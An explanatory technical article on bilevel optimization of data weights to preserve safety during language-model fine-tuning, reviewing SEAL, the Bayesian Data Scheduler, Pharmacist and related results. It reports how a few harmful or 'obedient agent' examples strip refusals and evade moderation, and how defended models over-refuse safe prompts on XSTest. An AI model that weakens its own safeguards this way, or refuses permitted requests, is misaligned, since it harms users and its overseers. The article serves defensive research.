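# Bilevel optimization of data weights for safety-preserving fine-tuning

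## Why fine-tuning data is weighted, and the two nested problems

Bilevel optimization of data weights is a way to fine-tune a language model on new data while keeping the safety behaviour that its developer trained into it. Each example in the new data gets a data weight, which sets how strongly it counts in training. An algorithm searches for weights such that a model trained on the weighted data still does well on a separate collection of trusted, safe examples. The method is called "bilevel" because one optimization problem, choosing the weights, contains another, training the model.

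### Fine-tuning and what it does to refusals

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of prompts and desired responses. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of the desired response become more probable. The loss of a single example, as Shen, Chen and colleagues define it in *SEAL* (2024), a bilevel method for safety-preserving fine-tuning, is

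$$\ell(\theta;z)=-\frac{1}{d_y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_y}\log P_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

Here $z=(x,y)$ is an example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, $d_y$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<j}$ denotes the response tokens before the $j$-th, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters that training changes. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3, or 0.34. If it gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average of this loss over all examples, with equal weight on each.

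Fine-tuning can train all of a model's parameters or only a small added set. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameter matrices, trains small extra matrices, and adds their product to the originals, which saves a lot of memory. In both cases, $\theta$ denotes the parameters being trained. Model parameters are also called "weights", but a data weight is a multiplier on one example's loss.

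Before release, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and methods that learn from comparisons between responses, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Further fine-tuning can undo this safety training. In the classic demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to a fresh set of harmful requests from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps.

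Fine-tuning made the models less safe even when the examples were not harmful. Ten conversations in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", none with toxic wording, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. A single pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

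The problem persists. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report models that fulfilled almost no harmful requests at first and up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, while accuracy on a science question set fell by only about 10%. They also found that subsets of benign examples did comparable damage whether drawn at random or from either end of a ranking by gradient. Shen and colleagues start from the premise that fitting certain fine-tuning examples raises the loss on safe examples, so finding those examples and giving them less weight helps. If any hundred benign examples erode refusals about equally, there is little basis for weighting some benign examples below others. The premise looks much more plausible for a dataset that mixes ordinary examples with plainly harmful ones.

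### Who would weight the data

One setting is fine-tuning as a service, where customers upload examples and the provider trains a model on them and gives the customers access to it. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Shen and colleagues treat the customer as a possible attacker. The attacker decides what the upload contains and what fraction of it is harmful (the harmful ratio), but does not need to know the model's parameters. The provider does not know the harmful ratio, but it controls the training and has a trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. Their method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, weights the uploaded examples during training.

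The other setting has no attacker. A developer owns a dataset that may contain harmful material and is too large to label by hand. For example, the set that Shen and colleagues built for their experiments has 90,000 ordinary instructions with responses and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. At a minute per example, one person would need almost 1,900 hours to read it. If the developer has no safety data of their own, Shen and colleagues suggest using an open-source set.

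Both settings use the same two kinds of data. The fine-tuning set is the task data to be weighted, whatever it contains. The safety set is the trusted data used to tune the weights, and it must be separate from the test sets used afterwards.

### The two problems written out

Shen and colleagues pose the task as follows:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\,z_{\text{safe}}^{j}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\sigma_1(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z^1)+\dots+\sigma_N(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z^N)}{N}$$

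The fine-tuning set has $N$ examples, $z^1$ to $z^N$. The learned parameters of the selector (which Shen and colleagues also call a "ranker") are $\omega$, in the simplest case one number per example. The function $\sigma$ turns those numbers into data weights, and $\sigma_i(\omega)$ is the weight on example $i$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the softmax, $\exp(\omega_i)/\sum_k\exp(\omega_k)$, which makes the weights positive and makes them add to one. The expression "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ at which the weighted loss is lowest. Finding that value is the inner problem, which is ordinary training except that some examples count more than others.

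The left side is the outer problem. It minimizes the model's unweighted average loss on the $M$ examples in the safety set, $z_{\text{safe}}^1$ to $z_{\text{safe}}^M$, by varying only $\omega$.

The notation $\theta^*(\omega)$ means that the trained model's parameters are a function of the data weights. Training again with different weights generally produces different parameters. The weights do not appear directly in the safety loss, so they can lower it only by changing what the model learns from the fine-tuning set.

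A model with one parameter shows the mechanism. Suppose a benign example has loss $(\theta-1)^2$, a harmful example has loss $\theta^2$, and the one safety example has loss $(\theta-1)^2$. If the benign example has weight $a$ and the harmful one has weight $1-a$, the weighted loss is lowest at $\theta^*=a$, so the safety loss after training is $(1-a)^2$. This is 0.25 with equal weights ($a=0.5$) and 0.01 with $a=0.9$. Minimizing the safety loss in the outer problem therefore moves weight towards the benign example, even though neither example is labelled as benign or harmful. The weights matter here because one parameter cannot fit both examples.

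The equals sign in the constraint assumes that the inner problem has a single solution, but a large model can often fit the same data in many ways. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formulation to a large low-quality dataset and a small high-quality one, but requires only that $\theta$ be one of the minimizers. The outer problem then optimizes over both the weights and the choice of minimizer.

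The outer loss also has no term for performance on the customer's task, which enters only through the inner problem. If all the weights could be zero, a provider could keep the model's original refusals by not training it. Xiao and colleagues point out that the softmax prevents this because its weights must add up to one.

Solving the two problems directly would require a complete training run for every trial setting of the data weights, and there may be 100,000 weights. Practical methods approximate the solution instead. SEAL, for example, uses a first-order penalty method that alternates between updating the model and updating the data weights.

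### Simpler procedures

The most obvious alternative to weighting is to classify each example as harmful or harmless and delete the harmful ones. Qi and colleagues tried this on their own attack data in 2023. OpenAI's moderation API flagged 17% of 100 harmful requests, and two other tools, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged 4% and 6%. The three tools flagged 21%, 17% and 27% of the harmful answers. GPT-4, with a detailed rubric, caught all 100 examples, so the poor figures partly reflect weak tools, and a moderation system built today would presumably do better. But GPT-4 flagged none of the "obedient agent" conversations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) likewise notes that benign examples can evade toxicity detection entirely and still weaken refusals. The difficulty goes beyond accuracy, because a classifier judges only the text of an example, while the bilevel problem concerns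 the effect of training this model on it alongside the other examples.

Another option is to score every example once, before training, and drop the lowest scorers. Data selection via importance resampling (DSIR), one of the baselines in the SEAL experiments, does roughly this. It counts short word sequences in the safe data and in the fine-tuning data, and favours examples whose wording is more typical of the safe data. The scores don't depend on the language model, whereas bilevel weights change during training as the model's losses change. SEAL also finishes by ranking the examples and fine-tuning on the top part of the list, but its ranking comes from the bilevel weights.

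The developer can also keep all the fine-tuning data and mix in safety examples, which takes little effort. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the ten "obedient agent" conversations, adding ten safety examples lowered it from 87.3% to 13.0%. With Alpaca, the drop was smaller, from 31.8% to 22.1% with 1,000 safety examples, and 500 did slightly better than 1,000. None of these mixtures brought the share back down to its level before fine-tuning.

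Mixing in safety examples leaves the harmful examples at full weight, so the safety examples have to outweigh them. In the one-parameter model, an equal mixture of the average fine-tuning loss and the safety loss gives $\theta=0.75$ and a safety loss of 0.06. Bilevel weights can bring the safety loss arbitrarily close to zero by shifting nearly all the weight to the benign example.

Xiao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They describe mixing as minimizing $\rho$ times the average fine-tuning loss plus $1-\rho$ times the loss on the trusted set, and show that the bilevel solution has a strictly lower trusted-set loss whenever $\rho$ exceeds

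$$\rho_c=\frac{\Delta_{\text{sft}}}{\Delta_{\text{val}}+\Delta_{\text{sft}}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{sft}}$ is the extra trusted-set loss that remains when a model fits the fine-tuning set as well as possible, and $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ is the fine-tuning loss that remains when a model fits the trusted set as well as possible. If several models fit equally well, both definitions use the one with the lowest remaining loss. If $\Delta_{\text{sft}}$ is 0.1 and $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2.

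The theorem is weaker than it may seem. It assumes that some parameters fit every fine-tuning example perfectly, that no model is optimal on both sets, and that at least one fine-tuning example is fully compatible with the trusted set. It also compares exact solutions, which real training runs only approach. And a low loss on the trusted set is easy to get by training on that set and ignoring the task, which is nearly what mixing does when $\rho$ is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a second result about the fine-tuning examples. Under the same assumptions, the bilevel solution puts all of its weight on examples compatible with the trusted set. If 90 of 100 examples are compatible, mixing leaves 10% of the weight on the other ten, whatever the value of $\rho$.

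### From mislabelled images to safety data

Learned example weights predate chat models. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) posed the same two nested problems for image classification. Its training sets had wrong labels or far too many images of one class. One test used 5,000 images of handwritten fours and nines, most of them nines.

Existing rules of thumb for weighting data with wrong labels or rare classes contradicted each other. It makes sense to favor low-loss examples when some labels are wrong, because a high loss often indicates an error, but to favor high-loss examples when a class is rare, because those tend to be the rare ones. Neither rule works for a dataset with both problems. Ren and colleagues argued that the problem is not properly defined without a small, clean, balanced held-out set, and that the best weights minimize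 the loss on that set. Their algorithm computes new weights for each batch of training images.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a function. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, takes an example's current loss as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. A clean, balanced held-out set guides the network's training. In the class-imbalance experiments, this set contained ten images per class. The learned functions resembled the hand-made rules, giving high-loss examples more weight when the data was imbalanced and less when the labels were noisy, but no one had to choose the rule in advance. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) groups the two papers under the name "meta reweighting".

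SEAL, which appeared in October 2024, replaced the clean labels in the held-out set with safe responses. The mathematics hardly changed, but a low weight now meant something different. In the image experiments, the held-out set and the final test covered the same task, so an example that hurt held-out performance was bad for that task. A safety set may have little to do with the customer's task, so an excellent example of legal drafting or medical question answering can lose weight merely because training on it makes the model refuse less often. The model then performs worse on the customer's task, and how much worse has to be measured separately.

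### Measures and test sets

Studies of these methods report several different percentages.

| Measure | What it counts | Test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate (Qi and colleagues) | Answers with the worst rating on a scale of 1 to 5 | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 |
| Harmful score (Hu and colleagues) | Answers marked unsafe | 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails | A moderation model |
| Attack success rate (Guo and colleagues) | Answers marked unsafe | HEx-PHI | A language model |
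| Win rate (Shen and colleagues) | Answers preferred to those of a reference model | Anthropic HH, SlimOrca, HEx-PHI | GPT-4 |

Lower values are safer for the first three. Qi and colleagues also report a "harmfulness score", the average rating on a scale of 1 to 5, which is a different measure from the later harmful score despite the similar name. Harmful score and attack success rate both measure the fraction of answers that are unsafe, but they use different prompts and judges, so a harmful score of 10 and an attack success rate of 10% do not necessarily mean two models are equally safe.

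In the SEAL paper, Shen and colleagues calculate each model's win rate against a model that received standard fine-tuning on the whole dataset, so 50 is parity. A win rate of 60 on harmful prompts means that GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer 60% of the time. The reference model may itself have lost many of its refusals, so the win rate does not measure how many harmful requests the new model fulfils. Xiao and colleagues use Llama-3-8B as the reference, so their win rates are not comparable with those in the SEAL paper.

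Qi and colleagues built the HEx-PHI benchmark from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. It contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use, such as malware and fraud. Llama-2's initial 0.3% corresponds to one of these instructions.

BeaverTails is a public collection of prompts and answers with safety annotations. Hu and colleagues take the harmful part of their fine-tuning sets from it, their safety set from an enriched version of it, and their 1,000 test prompts from its test portion. Because the attack, defence and test data share a source, defending is easier than it would be against unfamiliar material. Hu and colleagues also ran separate tests with attack data from elsewhere.

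Anthropic HH consists of paired multi-turn dialogues between a person and an assistant, made for training models to be both helpful and harmless (hence "HH"). A higher win rate on it can come from better refusals or from more useful answers. In the SEAL experiments, the instruction-following dataset SlimOrca represents the target task, and the win rate on its held-out prompts measures how well the model learned that task.

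## Choosing the held-out safety objective

The choice of safety set determines what the weights favour, because neither of the two nested problems refers to harm. An example gains weight if training on it lowers the loss on the safety set, and loses weight if training on it raises that loss. In the one-parameter model, the safety example had the same loss as the benign one, $(\theta-1)^2$. If the developer replaces it with a safety example that has the harmful example's loss, $\theta^2$, the safety loss after training becomes $a^2$, where $a$ is the weight on the benign example. The same algorithm then moves nearly all the weight to the harmful example.

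Two published experiments used the same pair of instruction datasets in opposite roles. To test SEAL on benign data, Shen and colleagues used Alpaca-cleaned as the safety set and weighted examples from OpenOrca, taking 49,900 examples from each. To improve data quality, Xiao and colleagues used OpenOrca as the trusted set and weighted Alpaca-cleaned. The algorithm works with either arrangement because the experimenter chooses which dataset to trust.

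### What the published safety sets contain

In the main SEAL experiments, the safety set consists of 112,000 SlimOrca examples that Shen and colleagues withheld from the fine-tuning set. These are instructions with good answers, not harmful requests with refusals. The fine-tuning set, RedOrca, also takes its ordinary instructions from SlimOrca, but its potentially unsafe exchanges come from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. A selector can therefore lower the safety loss by favouring SlimOrca examples over red-teaming examples, whether or not the red-teaming examples are harmful.

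Hu and colleagues use harmful prompts with safe answers, 1,000 of them by default. Xiao and colleagues tried two safety sets with RedOrca. One, BlueOrca, contains safe data from SlimOrca, much like the set in the SEAL paper. The other is a version of Anthropic HH for training reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Offline bilevel selection gave a held-out loss of 0.85 on BlueOrca and 0.53 on the Anthropic HH data, compared with 0.88 and 0.58 for an equal mixture of the safety set and the fine-tuning set. The weights improved the outer objective, but these losses don't measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

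| Study | Safety set | Fine-tuning set | What a low outer loss favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, main experiments | SlimOrca | RedOrca | Resemblance to clean instruction data |
| Shen and colleagues, benign-data test | Alpaca-cleaned | OpenOrca | Resemblance to clean instruction data |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful prompts with safe answers | Task data plus harmful examples | Refusal of harmful prompts |
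| Xiao and colleagues | BlueOrca | RedOrca | Resemblance to clean instruction data |
| Xiao and colleagues | Anthropic HH, reward-model version | RedOrca | Resemblance to preferred dialogue |

Suppose the fine-tuning set contains a request for ways to open a locked car without the key, with an answer in numbered steps. The answer is complete and well organized, so training on it probably makes good SlimOrca answers more likely, and the example would rank high with a SlimOrca safety set. It would rank low with a safety set of refusals, because training on it makes the model more likely to comply with doubtful requests. With preference data, its rank would depend on which answers people preferred in similar dialogues. A one-line refusal of the same request would probably rank high with the refusal set and low with SlimOrca.

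Similarity to clean instruction data is a weak proxy for refusal. Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca alone raised the harmfulness rate of both models they tested, so a model can learn this kind of data and still refuse less often. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues used the benign dataset Alpaca-cleaned as SEAL's safety set, the win rate on the harmful prompts of HEx-PHI was 52.58, slightly below the 53.48 from selecting examples at random.

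### Why the loss uses fixed answers

Both SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler evaluate the model on answers that exist before training starts. The loss on a safety example is the negative log-probability of its answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues arrive at this loss through probability theory. They assume that the likelihood of the safety set, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is proportional to

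$$\prod_{j=1}^{M}\exp\big(-\ell(\theta;z_{\text{safe}}^{j})\big)$$

The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the losses on the $M$ safety examples plus a constant, so making the safety set more likely is the same as lowering its total loss.

Fixed answers are convenient because they make the loss a smooth function of the parameters $\theta$. One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes its gradient. Scoring the model's own answers would take far more computation, because the model would have to generate an answer to each safety prompt at every step and a judge would have to score it. The score also has no direct derivative with respect to $\theta$, because the model generates each answer by picking discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning can estimate a gradient from many sampled answers, but the estimate is noisy.

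A low loss on held-out refusals does not guarantee that the model will refuse. When the training program computes the loss on each token, it supplies the correct tokens before it. In use, the model continues from its own tokens, so a bad start can keep it from refusing. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens. Model A gives the first token a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, so its loss is (1.20 + 0.19) / 20, or 0.07. Model B gives every token a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.11. Model A has the lower loss, but it begins this refusal only 30% of the time, while model B does so 90% of the time. Model B may drift from the exact wording later, but by then it has usually refused. The loss also does not account for good refusals in different words.

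The length of the answers can also affect how much each safety example counts. Shen and colleagues divide each loss by the number of tokens in the answer, so every example counts equally. Xiao and colleagues sum the loss over tokens, so a 200-token answer counts ten times as much as a 20-token refusal with the same loss per token.

A model that refuses everything can do very well on a safety set made up only of harmful prompts and refusals, because the set contains no example for which refusing is wrong. Hu and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Their model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 2.4%. One of the refused prompts asked for the best way to poison someone in the video game *The Witcher 3*. Hu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the base model's limited understanding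 of language, but they give no figure for the same model without their method, so the safety set may also be a cause.

The same test shows why refusal is an imperfect measure of safety. The model did not refuse 11.0% of the unsafe prompts, but at least one of its replies was safe. When asked why immigrants should not sit on the same aeroplane as white people, it said that they should be allowed to. An instruction dataset such as SlimOrca has the opposite weakness as a safety set, because it contains few prompts that a model should not answer.

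The loss also leaves out any harm that the safety set does not cover. If the set has prompts about weapons and fraud but none about self-harm, a fine-tuning example that weakens refusals only on self-harm can keep its weight. Hu and colleagues report low harmful scores against attack data from two other sources, but they compute those scores on BeaverTails prompts, so they tested unfamiliar training data but not unfamiliar questions.

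### Adding the customer's task

A developer who worries about task performance could add a second term to the outer loss:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z_{\text{safe}}^{j}\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z_{\text{task}}^{k}\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{task}}^1$ to $z_{\text{task}}^K$ are held-out examples of the task, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. In the one-parameter model, suppose the example with loss $\theta^2$ is valuable task data instead of harmful data, and a held-out task example has the same loss. The outer loss is then $(a-1)^2+\lambda a^2$, which is minimized at $a=1/(1+\lambda)$. The task example gets no weight when $\lambda=0$, but when $\lambda=0.25$ it gets a weight of 0.2 and the safety loss rises from 0 to 0.04.

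A constraint on the task loss would also work. If the developer requires a task loss of at most 0.49, then $a$ can be at most 0.7, and the lowest possible safety loss is 0.09. The limit is easier to interpret than $\lambda$ because it is the highest acceptable task loss, but it makes the optimization harder.

Both versions need clean task examples. A developer who owns the dataset can check a few hundred by hand. In fine-tuning as a service, the examples would have to come from the customer, who may be an attacker. Any harmful examples among them would increase the weight of harmful training data.

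Neither SEAL nor the Bayesian Data Scheduler uses a separate task term. In one theorem, Hu and colleagues use a clean held-out task set to define ideal weights, then measure the error of the learned weights against them. Their algorithm does not use this set.

Xiao and colleagues do pose a constrained version, in which they minimize the loss on the trusted set over models that are "weakly Pareto optimal" for the fine-tuning losses, meaning that no other model does better on every fine-tuning example at once. This constraint is a very weak guarantee of task performance. Under their assumption that some model fits every example perfectly, their proof shows that a model meets the constraint if it fits just one fine-tuning example perfectly, even out of 100,000.

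In the main SEAL experiments, the safety set and the task test both consist of SlimOrca data, so the safety loss also partly measures task performance. This overlap makes task performance easier to keep. A safety set made up of refusals would rarely overlap with a customer's task in this way.

### How much safety data is enough

Hu and colleagues varied the size of the safety set while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to classify sentences as positive or negative. The fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They compared their method with Booster, a defence that makes the model more resistant to harmful training steps by simulating them before the customer's data arrives.

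| Safety examples | Harmful score, Bayesian Data Scheduler | Harmful score, Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.70 | 62.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 8.30 |
| 1,500 | 1.30 | 8.10 |

The harmful score comes from 1,000 test prompts, so the difference between 1.70 and 1.20 is five answers. Classification accuracy also barely changed. On this task, 100 examples worked about as well as 1,500.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler's size test does not show that 100 safety examples are enough to learn good data weights, because those examples also train the model directly. Each step trains the model on both the safety set and the weighted fine-tuning set, and the customer receives that model. When Hu and colleagues removed the safety set, the harmful score rose to 77.90, but doing so took away both the direct safety training and the guidance for the weights. SEAL trains its final model only on the selected fine-tuning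 examples, so the safety set can help only through the selection. The size test is therefore not evidence that SEAL would work with 100 examples.

Drawing the safety, attack and test data from the same source also made it easier for a small safety set to work. A hundred examples can represent one dataset fairly well, but they cannot cover every kind of harmful data a customer might upload. And because the outer problem learns 1,000 data weights from only 100 safety examples, it can easily overfit them.

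The number of harmful examples in the fine-tuning set seems to matter less than one might expect. With 1,000 safety examples, the harmful score was 1.30 when 3,000 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The exception was an entirely harmful fine-tuning set, for which Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safety examples to get more stable results. This makes sense because the softmax leaves all the weight on harmful examples when there are no benign ones to take it, so the safety examples have to counteract them through direct training.

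### Ranking the safety data itself

A provider can also use bilevel optimization to choose the safety data. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, rank the examples that a provider uses to align a model before any customer uploads anything. Their problem is

$$\min_{w}\ f\big(\theta^*(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta)$$

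The inner problem trains the model on the alignment data, weighting the loss $g_i$ on the $i$-th example by the softmax weight $\gamma_i(w)$. The outer problem takes that model, applies one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the harmful-data loss $h$, and measures the loss $f$ on a separate set of alignment examples. The best weights produce a model that still has a low loss on these examples after the simulated attack.

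For example, let $f(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2$, $h(\theta)=\theta^2$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The harmful step moves the model from $\theta$ to $0.8\theta$. The best model has $\theta=1$ without this step and $\theta=1.25$ with it, because the step moves $1.25$ back to $1$. The outer objective therefore favours alignment data that moves the model past $\theta=1$ to offset the harmful step.

Liu and colleagues make the problem easier to solve by replacing the full inner training with a single gradient step from a fixed starting model and treating a term with second derivatives as a constant. The outer objective uses 200 validation examples and 200 harmful ones. Needing harmful examples is a drawback because a defender cannot know in advance what an attacker will upload, as Hu and colleagues argue about simulated attacks in general.

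In the main test, Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails alignment examples and aligned Llama-2-7B on them. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples that mixed grade-school maths problems with 0% to 30% harmful data. The harmful score averaged 61.58, compared with 65.12 for 5,000 random alignment examples and 62.08 for all 11,604. Accuracy on the maths problems averaged 13.80%, compared with 12.44% for the random examples.

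Pharmacist's gain over random selection is fairly consistent. With 10% harmful data, the gain was 2.7 points on Gemma-2-9B, 3.8 on Llama-2-7B and 4.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. But more than half of the answers remained unsafe on every model, and using all the alignment data produced slightly fewer unsafe answers on average (59.00%, compared with 59.97% for Pharmacist). Liu and colleagues claim that Pharmacist has the highest average accuracy in this comparison, but in their table random selection averages 43.60% and Pharmacist 42.23%.

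Switching to another alignment dataset made a much bigger difference than selecting within one. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,500 of the 5,018 examples in RepNoise-Refusal, the average harmful score was 25.88 with Pharmacist and 29.52 with random selection. Random examples from RepNoise-Refusal beat the best selection from BeaverTails by 32 points, with half as many examples. A provider with limited time would probably do better to compare several sources of safety data before ranking examples within any one.

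Selection took 3.87 hours and shortened the alignment run from 3.01 hours to 1.29, so it saves time overall only if the provider aligns at least three models on the selected data.

### Keeping the data apart

The outer problem fits the data weights to the safety set, so a low loss on that set is weak evidence of safety. A developer also needs separate data for tuning settings such as the penalty strength or the share of examples to keep, and test prompts used for neither fitting nor tuning. Checking for duplicates across the three sets is worthwhile because some public safety datasets are edited versions of others, such as the enriched version of BeaverTails.

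The held-out test should include whole categories of harm that the safety set lacks, because a random split of one dataset puts the same kinds of harm in every part. A developer could check which HEx-PHI categories the safety set covers and report the others separately. Each category has only 30 prompts, so a single answer changes its rate by 3.3 percentage points, and the missing categories need extra prompts. The test should score answers that the model writes. It should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

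## Representing the weights, and when they change the model

The safety set determines which examples should gain weight. The function $\sigma$, which turns the selector's parameters into data weights, also affects how far each weight can move. For the Bayesian Data Scheduler, Hu and colleagues compared three choices of $\sigma$, each with one selector value $w_i$ per example. They start every selector value at 0.1, so with 1,000 examples the starting weights differ greatly between the three functions.

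| Form | Data weight | Possible values | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $w_i$ | Any number | 0.1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+\exp(-w_i))$ | Between 0 and 1 | 0.525 |
| Softmax | $\exp(w_i)/\sum_k\exp(w_k)$ | Between 0 and 1, adding to one | 0.001 |

### Which way each form moves the weights

In principle, the update compares an example's loss under the joint model, trained on both the safety set and the weighted fine-tuning set, with its loss under a reference copy trained only on the weighted fine-tuning set. Hu and colleagues drop the reference loss because a model trained only on that data should fit it almost perfectly. The update then uses only the joint model's loss $\ell_i$ and adjusts the selector values to lower $\sum_k\sigma_k(w)\,\ell_k$, holding the losses fixed.

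With the identity, the derivative of this sum with respect to $w_i$ is $\ell_i$, so each step changes $w_i$ in proportion to $-\ell_i$. With the sigmoid, the change is proportional to $-\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,\ell_i$. The loss is never negative, so both forms lower the weight of every example, benign or harmful, that the model does not fit perfectly.

The softmax behaves differently because its weights share a fixed total. Raising $w_i$ increases $\sigma_i$ at the rate $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ and lowers every other weight $\sigma_k$ at the rate $\sigma_i\sigma_k$. Adding up these effects gives a change proportional to

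$$-\sigma_i\Big(\ell_i-\sum_k\sigma_k\ell_k\Big)$$

The sum in the brackets is the weighted average loss. An example's selector value rises if its loss is below this average and falls if its loss is above it.

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, and each starts with a weight of 1/3. The average loss is 1.5. The table shows the change in each selector value for a step size of 1.

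| Loss | Identity | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.22 | +0.17 |
| 3.0 | −3.00 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

After one softmax step, the weights are 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19, and the average loss is 1.16. After a second step, the weights are 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The middle example's selector value rose in both steps, but its weight fell in the second because the first example's selector value rose faster. The average loss is now 0.98, so the middle example's selector value also starts to fall. If the losses never changed, nearly all the weight would end up on the first example.

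With the identity and a smaller step size of 0.1, the third example's weight goes from 0.33 to 0.03 and then to −0.27. A negative weight trains the model to make the response less probable, without limit. The sigmoid avoids negative weights, but all its weights drift towards zero.

These results depend on using the raw loss. With the full loss gap, an example that the joint model fits better than the reference copy does would gain weight under all three forms. The raw loss also does not distinguish difficult examples from harmful ones. Suppose the reference copy's losses on the three examples are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. The gaps are then 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8, so the first two examples conflict equally little with the safety set, although the second has twice the raw loss of the first. The softmax cancels only the part of the reference loss that is the same for all examples.

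### What the comparison of the three forms found

Hu and colleagues tested the three forms on SST2, a sentiment classification task, with 10% harmful data. The softmax gave a harmful score of 1.20 and an accuracy of 93.69%. The sigmoid gave 16.70 and 92.23%, and the identity gave 16.50 and 0.00%.

They argue that the identity and the sigmoid lower all the weights, which effectively discards the fine-tuning data. This fits the identity model's accuracy, since Llama-2-7B also scores 0% on SST2 before fine-tuning, but it does not fit the other results. The sigmoid model got only about 13 fewer of the 872 test sentences right than the softmax model, so it clearly learned from the fine-tuning set. And a model that ignored the fine-tuning set would train almost entirely on refusals, which should give a harmful score near 1. More likely, the sigmoid left the harmful examples with enough weight for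 the model to learn them, while negative weights damaged the identity model.

The softmax and sigmoid forms also differ in the total weight they give the fine-tuning set. In the published objective, each of the 1,000 safety examples has a weight of 1. The softmax weights of all the fine-tuning examples sum to 1, while the sigmoid weights initially sum to 525. The softmax model could therefore be safer only because the fine-tuning set has less influence on its training.

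A separate experiment makes that less likely. Hu and colleagues kept the softmax but added a Gaussian prior, a penalty that pulls every selector value towards the same mean. The harmful score rose to between 20.10 and 21.80 for all five priors they tried, even though the total weight was still 1. Even the widest prior, with a standard deviation of 10, is strong enough to limit the softmax update, which is small because it contains the factor $\sigma_i$, initially 1/1,000. For an example whose loss is 2 above the average, the prior and the update balance when its selector value is about 0.2 below the mean, which lowers its weight by only 18%. If the code follows the published equations, the priors kept the weights nearly equal, and the defence needed unequal weights to work.

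Hu and colleagues also varied the starting selector value from 0.001 to 10 and concluded that the method is insensitive to it, because the harmful score stayed between 1.10 and 1.50. But adding the same constant to every selector value leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so all five runs started with identical weights. The experiment is more useful as a measure of random variation between runs, which is about 0.4 points.

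### One number per example, or a network that reads it

Giving each example its own selector value is simple and adds little training time. In a timing test, an epoch (one pass through the fine-tuning set) took 2.04 minutes with this version of the Bayesian Data Scheduler and 2.01 minutes with ordinary fine-tuning. But the learned values apply only to those examples. If the customer uploads another thousand examples, the provider has to learn another thousand values.

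The alternative is a network that takes an example as input and outputs its selector value. Shu and colleagues' network for images took only the example's loss as input, but the one in the Bayesian Data Scheduler takes the text. It is a language model with 125 million parameters, whose internal representations are averaged over the example's tokens to give a vector of 768 numbers. A linear layer turns this vector into the selector value. Training works as before, except that each update changes the network's parameters instead of changing the selector values directly. Similar examples therefore tend to get similar weights, and the network can score examples it wasn't trained on.

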